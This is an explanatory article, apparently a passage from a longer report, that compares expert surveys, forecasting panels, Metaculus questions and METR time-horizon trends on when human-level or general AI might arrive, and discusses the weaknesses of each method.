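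Averaging also lets a minority strongly affect the early part of the group's curve. If one researcher in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the other nine gave it no chance, the average for 2027 would be 10%, even though nobody gave that answer. The 2016 results show a similar pattern. The averaged curve for full automation reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122, but the median answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* were 50 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 50% chance. A typical respondent therefore expected the 10% point much later than the averaged curve suggests. The two forms of the question may explain some of the difference, since only respondents who were given fixed probabilities named years directly.

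### The dates in four surveys

The first three rows below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which AI Impacts published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. The last row uses Portfolio's report of the dates in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
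|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that figure before AI Impacts made small changes to its code and data cleaning that moved the result by a year. Grace wrote that the timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016, because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date had moved by only about two. Portfolio makes the change look larger in the same way when it reports that the wait fell 27 years, from 45 in 2016 to 18 in 2024, since the expected date moved by only 19.

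Nearly all of this movement came after the release of ChatGPT. The date for HLMI moved one year in the six years to 2022, then 13 years in the next 15 months, and another five by the end of 2024. By 2023, AI Impacts had tripled the number of venues it recruited from, which could have changed the result, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form, the change was also very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

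The 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two forms of the question, so the survey is less reliable on the exact year researchers expect HLMI than on whether they now expect it sooner. AI Impacts kept the wording the same, so a change in wording can't explain the earlier dates. Even the form that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

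The average forecast for HLMI moved between 2022 and 2023, but individual forecasts varied widely in both years. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Many respondents may not realise how divided the field is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% said "not much".

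The early part of the combined forecast changed much less than the middle. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

### Why would jobs take longer than tasks?

Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Yet in all four surveys, respondents put full automation more than half a century later than HLMI. AI Impacts generally gives alternative versions of a question to different random groups, so the contradiction is probably between groups, with few individuals having given both dates.

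Only the HLMI question included the condition that science continues undisrupted, which might explain some of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption likely enough to delay the 50% date by about 70 years.

The questions asked before the one about full automation seem a more promising explanation. AI Impacts first asked people when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to say when that would happen, before asking about all occupations. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to have its difficulties in mind, whereas the phrase "every task" doesn't suggest any particular obstacle.

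The occupations that people named in 2023 fit this explanation. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. People who work in computing most often chose computing as a job that machines would take over last. Their own occupation may seem harder to automate because they know its difficulties in detail, or because they find it hard to picture a machine doing their work.

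AI Impacts suggests, based on its experience testing the questions, that some respondents may also have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as purely mental. That would reasonably explain a gap, but those respondents would have answered a narrower question than the one asked, because HLMI covers every task, including physical ones.

AI Impacts made a third estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of research had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The direct forecasts from the same survey were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The third estimate gives only weak support to the HLMI date, because the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, and a single area reaching human level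 is a much smaller achievement than machines doing everything.

The later date is hard to believe if one accepts the earlier one. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected the world to have AI that could do everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Machines would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans during that time, so automating the few remaining jobs should not take another seventy years. He concluded that respondents had not thought hard about what the world would look like after HLMI.

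Someone persuaded by Mowshowitz's argument could correct either date, by bringing full automation forward to the 2040s or by deciding that people had said "every task" without enough thought and moving HLMI back. Grace admitted in 2022 that her headline forecast was "biasedly not including data" from the question about full automation. Most news reports have also left out that data, so the public has mainly heard the earlier date.

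The forecast for full automation is also less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by autumn 2023, which suggests that few respondents had a firm view. The gap was smallest in the 2024 survey, but according to Portfolio, AI Impacts still doesn't know why the gap exists.

### Milestones expected by 2028

The questions about specific tasks are easier to answer and will be easier to check. In these questions, AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to, whether or not any laboratory has already built such a system.

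In 2023 the combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Several had reached that level by 2028:

- building a website that processes payments, from scratch
- writing a new song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a popular musician
- downloading an LLM and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) without human help.

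For the six harder tasks, the 50% date was more than ten years away. Respondents gave 12 years for replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper, 19 for researching and writing one, and 17 for installing the electrical wiring in a new house. They gave 22 years for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, and 27 for solving a long-standing problem such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem.

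This last forecast shows that the inconsistency goes beyond questions about jobs. Its date, 27 years from 2023, is 2050, three years after the 50% date for HLMI. But machines that do every task better than people would already be better at solving famous mathematical problems. Different people answered the two questions, and three years is a small gap in forecasts this long. Still, researchers seem to set a higher bar when they imagine a particular hard task than when they imagine all tasks together.

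The dates for tasks also moved much less than the date for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that were the same in 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year. Tasks that people already expected within a decade had less room to move than HLMI, which they expected in 2060. But the 13-year change for HLMI is so much larger that part of it may reflect a general sense that AI was moving fast, rather than a fresh look at what particular systems could do. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, the later surveys gave later dates.

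### Who answers, and who does not

Most published criticism of the surveys concerns who takes part. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader called lilly objected that a 15% response rate left plenty of room for bias. Researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

Grace replies in the *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for this kind of survey. She cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a 4% response rate. These comparisons counter the charge that AI Impacts did an unusually poor job, but a typical response rate can still produce a biased sample if the people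 who replied think differently from those who didn't.

Her evidence about the respondents is more useful. Around 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about catastrophe. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been AI safety specialists. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else.

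AI Impacts also looked up details of researchers who had not responded. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a sample with a proportionate share of them would have produced a slightly earlier date.

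These are good checks against the accusation that worried researchers dominated the survey, but they are weaker evidence about timelines. Researchers who are excited about fast progress have more reason to answer an invitation about "the future of AI progress" than those who find such speculation silly. Comparing men with women, or Asia with Europe, would not reveal this bias if it were equally strong in each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also raises the concern that surveys like this may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

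The 2024 survey probably also has a bias in the other direction. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are under-represented, because those companies have published less and less at the conferences it uses to find people to survey. Company staff often have shorter timelines. Nobody has measured how far either bias moves the final date, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

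Some have also questioned the organisers' motives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the 2023 survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from the harm AI already does. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of it goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Her account of her own incentives can't settle the matter, but organisers who wanted to make AI look imminent would be unlikely to publish an estimate of 2116 alongside the one of 2047.

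AI Impacts largely accepts that AI researchers may be poor forecasters, and adds that they may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect progress. Grace defends the survey by arguing that governments have to bet on the future of AI anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is a fair reason to pay attention to the results, but it does not make the difference between 2042 and 2047 meaningful for planning, and Grace herself says the numbers should be treated as rough estimates.

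### More recent surveys

AI Impacts published the 2024 answers 21 months after collecting them, and they predate most of the events that changed the minds of well-known researchers in 2026. The forecast date for HLMI had moved five years closer in the 14 months before December 2024, so it may well have moved again since.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society behind one of the six venues, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the method and gave no date, so the figure doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far away, though people often cite it as evidence of that. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of today's models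 will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2030. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. By 2025 companies were already combining larger models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, and some respondents may have been thinking only of larger models.

The technology news site Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after OpenAI released Astra. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected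 it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% said it was impossible.

In total, 66% thought AGI was already here or would be by about 2031, yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers, presumably because they expect a breakthrough within five years. Another 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

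Cybernews asked about AI that can match a well-educated person at intellectual work, which is a much lower bar than the one AI Impacts used: doing every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than any worker. Comparing the Cybernews result with the AI Impacts date of 2042 therefore doesn't show that researchers moved their forecasts forward by a decade in two years. Cybernews also polled only 103 researchers. Even with a random sample of that size, the 66% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and people who choose to answer an online poll about AI are not a random sample. The poll is still useful because its respondents had seen the models of 2026.

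## What do forecasting panels and prediction platforms expect?

AI Impacts draws up a new list of researchers for each survey, so some of the change in its forecast dates may come from a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and score predictions, surveys the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and a median arrival year of 2050 if it did. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the median forecast for the arrival of a "general AI system" was in the early 2030s.

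### How LEAP works

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. They receive a new survey, or wave, about once a month. The institute looked for prominent people governments would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a representative sample of AI researchers. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

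For many questions, panelists give three numbers. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The 25th percentile was 9%, meaning a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%. Panelists also explain their answers in writing.

Asking for a range lets the institute compare how unsure each person is with how much people disagree. Over the first three waves, the average variance within each person's own forecast made up 49% of the total variance, and differences between people made up the other 51%. About half of the uncertainty would therefore have remained even if all the experts had agreed on a central forecast.

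The institute scores forecasts on most LEAP questions against published data, such as benchmark scores or electricity statistics. No official statistic will show whether AGI exists, so for questions like this the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel will later say. These forecasts can be scored, but they depend on how panelists expect each other to answer as well as on what they think about AI.

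### The Wave 8 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes the milestone less precisely, as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sounds like a higher standard.

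Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption that AGI arrives this century:

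| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 (estimate) | 6–8% | 4.5–7% |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median falls at about 2057.

The figures for 2030 depend on how the first 25% is assumed to be spread over the years from May 2026 to the end of 2039. If every year gets an equal share, about a third falls before the end of 2030, which gives 8% with the condition and 7% without it. It seems more natural for the chance to start low and grow, as it does on the curve F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k) when k is above one. Here t is the number of years since May 2026, s sets how far the curve stretches and k sets its shape. With s = 31.5 and k = 1.49, the curve passes almost exactly through all three of the experts' dates and gives 5.6% by the end of 2030 with the condition, or 4.5% without it.

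The median answers imply roughly a one-in-twenty chance that the panel will recognise AGI by the end of the decade. This is an approximation because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the others. A sizeable minority could also put the chance for 2030 at 50% without moving any of these medians. And since the question is about a vote, a system could meet the definition some time before most panelists accept that it does. The panel is due to end two decades before 2050, so nobody knows who would be voting then.

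Wave 8 also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Respondents answered using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

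Levels 9 and 10 are the closest match to transformative AI in any of these forecasts. Experts gave them a combined 35% chance by 2040, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may be because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. The two forecasts are also compatible, since AI can be transformative without being AGI.

Expectations had risen since the first wave. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely outcome moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than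 one. The institute gave no earlier figure for the AGI question, so this result does not show whether the panel's AGI dates had moved.

Two later waves asked panelists what would follow from different speeds of AI progress, but did not ask again when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ended on 10 June. Wave 10 ended on 7 July and dealt with possible benefits. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Although the scenario assumes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks,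 the 5% forecast is far below what some company leaders have suggested. It would still be extraordinary growth for a rich country.

### What did the 23% mean?

The scenarios in those waves come from a question in LEAP's first wave, which described three versions of the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate version falls between them. All three describe what AI can do, regardless of how widely people use it.

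The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances that the world would be closest to those scenarios. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

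A forecast of an election shows the problem. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win. In the same way, a panelist's forecast of how many colleagues will choose "rapid" is different from the panelist's own probability of rapid progress. Call that probability p, and suppose the panelist expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it otherwise. The expected share is then

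s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, then s is 36%. The institute scores these answers by their squared error, so forecasters do best on average by giving the expected share, which would be 36% for this panelist.

Solving the formula for p gives p = (s − b)/(a − b). If a panelist answered 23% and expected a to be 90% and b to be 20%, the probability of rapid progress was about 4%. If b was 5% instead, it was about 21%. The institute did not ask for a or b, so nobody can calculate p from the published figure.

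It is also doubtful that many people did this calculation. titotal points out that the question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and that at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. Anyone who simply gave their own probability would have given the number the institute originally said it had. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

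The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that without a vote there would be nothing to score. Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organisers, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will describe progress as rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say could still be informative. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question. titotal suggested asking both, so that readers could tell someone who expects slow progress from someone who distrusts the panel.

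Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, although Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than this could only choose "slow", and reading such an ambitious lowest option may have pushed their other answers up. An organiser replied that some participants had instead complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

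These problems affect the AGI question in Wave 8 much less, because the institute asked for a probability there. The 80% is therefore a probability, although it is still the probability of a majority vote. A later study by Karger and colleagues also asked about three scenarios for 2030, surveying 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the groups gave broadly similar answers, though superforecasters leaned more towards slow progress, and that people within each group disagreed widely.

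### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus users assign a probability to every possible date and can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a community median that gives more weight to recent ones. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and confusing them can put the quoted date off by several years.

The easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asked when a single system would pass four tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists them as a Turing test, a score of at least 600 on the math section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), a set of language puzzles called the Winograd Challenge, and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must not need excessive training data. The word "weakly" was added later, and the question's older title on Metaculus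 was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.

The harder question opened in August 2020 and drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, gives the first requirement as a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer questions from many academic fields and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, so a language model that could do all office work would still fail if it couldn't control the robot.

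The medians below for 2021 come from Astral Codex Ten, and the rest come from Metaculus. The Metaculus sources include *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) for August 2025 and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) for early 2025.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| Early 2025 or before | – | April 2030 |
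| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About July 2026, first reading | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| About July 2026, second reading | August 2028 | October 2032 |

At the end of 2022 the median for the harder question was around 2040, so most of the move towards earlier dates happened in the following two years or so. By October 2025 the median had moved later again, to 2033, in a year when several well-known forecasters also became more cautious. It then moved earlier in 2026. The two readings from that summer differ by nearly two years on the harder question and almost a year on the easier one, and it is unclear which came first. Both put general AI earlier than the October 2025 reading did, but later than the reading at the start of that year. Both also predate the release of Astra in September and the Riemann proof in November.

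Even the earlier of the 2026 readings is very uncertain. The middle half of the Metaculus distribution for the arrival of general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters put a one-in-four chance on a date after October 2036.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has stayed one to two years away since August 2025, although the language tests and school mathematics stopped being a challenge for leading models some time ago. This may be partly because the forecast also depends on whether anyone will run all four tests on one system, under the stated conditions, and announce the result. Companies gain little from running the test that uses a 1984 video game.

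LEAP's superforecasters have also distinguished between AI passing a test and what that would prove. In Wave 5, their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, was 2028, earlier than the experts' date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the institute calling them "bullish", because many of them thought the test favoured machines by including so many questions about weather, sport and financial data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in playing down AI's forecasting ability, but the objection comes from what the panelists themselves wrote.

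Metaculus medians are not always consistent with each other either. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's question also showed a median of 32.8 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to the date for weakly general AI gives mid-2030, three years before the median for general AI. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that superintelligence will arrive before a machine can build a model car, which the general AI question requires. But adding medians is only a rough guide, and just 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

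### Why the dates differ

In October 2025, Metaculus users put the milestones in the site's two questions nearly six years apart, which gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. In LEAP, where experts and superforecasters used the same definition of AGI, their forecasts differed by only three years. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar answers on most questions in the first three waves. This is weak evidence about views at the companies building the most advanced models, though, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

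The gap between LEAP and Metaculus is much larger. Metaculus does not assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so its dates of 2030 to 2033 should be compared with LEAP's overall median of about 2057. Differences in definition must account for some of this gap of roughly 25 years. Apart from the robot, the Metaculus requirements are mostly exams, whereas LEAP requires a system to beat top professionals at nearly all of their work in every non-physical occupation. Who makes the forecasts probably matters too. The institute chose its experts for their prominence, while Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is close have more reason to follow a question about it. Bouchard adds that the site is popular in online communities where belief in near-term AGI is strong. Asking both groups the same question would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

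LEAP's date for AGI is later than AI Impacts' date for HLMI, which the researchers surveyed in December 2024 put at 2042. By definition, HLMI should arrive after LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. AI Impacts averages all respondents' curves and asks them to assume that science continues undisrupted, whereas LEAP reports the median answer and requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived.

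The LEAP panel and company leaders also clearly have a real disagreement. According to Murphy and colleagues, the leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Some leaders use a definition that is easy to meet, but Hassabis uses a demanding one, and in October 2026 he still expected AGI in two to three years. Under the same assumptions as the estimate for 2030, LEAP's median expert gives AGI only a 3% to 5% chance by the end of 2029. The panel answered five months before Hassabis did and had not seen Astra, so some of its members may since have moved towards his view, though they would have to move a long way to agree with him.

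## Why do some experts expect it within a few years?

Most people who expect transformative AI within a few years make versions of the same argument. Models have become steadily more capable, and the tasks they can finish have grown from ones that take people seconds to ones that take hours. AI already does much of the work of building AI. If these trends last another year or two, AI systems could take over AI research itself, and automated researchers could then develop the abilities that today's models lack. But the trends may slow down, and tests may make models look more useful than they are. The final step also depends on each generation of AI speeding up the next.

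### Progress since 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well they predicted data it had left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Testing the curves on unseen data is a good safeguard, since a flexible curve can fit almost any past data. But if a single technique caused the acceleration, progress may slow again once developers have had most of the benefit.

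Time horizons show a similar pattern. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Understanding AI gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, it estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

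*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about that revision, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies won't be able to keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of their computing power, so they could increase it much faster than the total, but they can't do that for long once the share is sizable. The post still treats the current pace as a sign that AGI could be about three years away.

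Some forecasters have found even their recent predictions too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

### From sixteen hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the number of doublings from one to the other is

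log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

Models are further from completing month-long tasks if they must succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. On METR's success curve, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the curve's steepness. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies that β is about 0.6. With the same β, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, which is 6.7 doublings short of a working month.

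The table counts from May 2026 and uses three doubling times: METR's 89 days, four months, and METR's original seven months. The four-month figure is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 4 to 4.5 months in Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Doubling time | Working month at 50% success | Working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
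| 4 months | 13.5 months (June 2027) | 27 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 47 months (April 2030) |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore doubles the wait, and many jobs need a higher rate than 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a graph with a 50% bar doesn't measure reliable performance, and that models would have far more room to improve if METR required 95%. On the same curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about seven minutes at 95%, although the curve may fit poorly so far from the middle.

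METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find a 50% horizon, it needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, and it has few that are long enough for the newest models to fail. Small changes in the results therefore change the estimate a lot. Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more doublings than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that even for the earlier Opus 4.5, METR thought the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited test data.

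METR's tasks also leave out much of ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small group of people drawn largely from its own circles. These problems affect how long a model's time horizon appears to be. They affect the trend less if they distort every model's results equally, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October figure is still far below 16 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months. At that rate,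 it would reach a working month in mid-2029.

The same calculation gives an 80% horizon that barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and critic of fast forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The curves are rough because they were fitted to only two points for each date, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. But if the pattern is real, agents are succeeding at longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A company could still use such agents widely by having people check their work, but it could not let them run unchecked for a month.

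### How much AI research does AI already do?

Companies report several measures of automation, and the largest numbers are usually for code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. AI can write a large share of the code while research gains only modestly, because programmers may use it to write code they would not have bothered to write before.

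Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research output. In a simple model for such an estimate, research output is C^s × O^(1−s), where C is the amount of coding, O is everything else a researcher does, and s is the importance of coding. If s is one third and O stays the same, eight times as much coding doubles the output. If s is one half, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. These estimates assume that a line of code is as valuable as it was before agents wrote it. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no one else had.

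Other estimates were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a forum post from the spring, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This estimate covers only the engineering part of research, so the overall gain would be smaller.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, on a measure that covers more than code. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Todd, whose review of past forecasts appears above, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz cites this extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as one of several methods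 that give similar dates. Todd's projection depends on the remaining work being no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken on.

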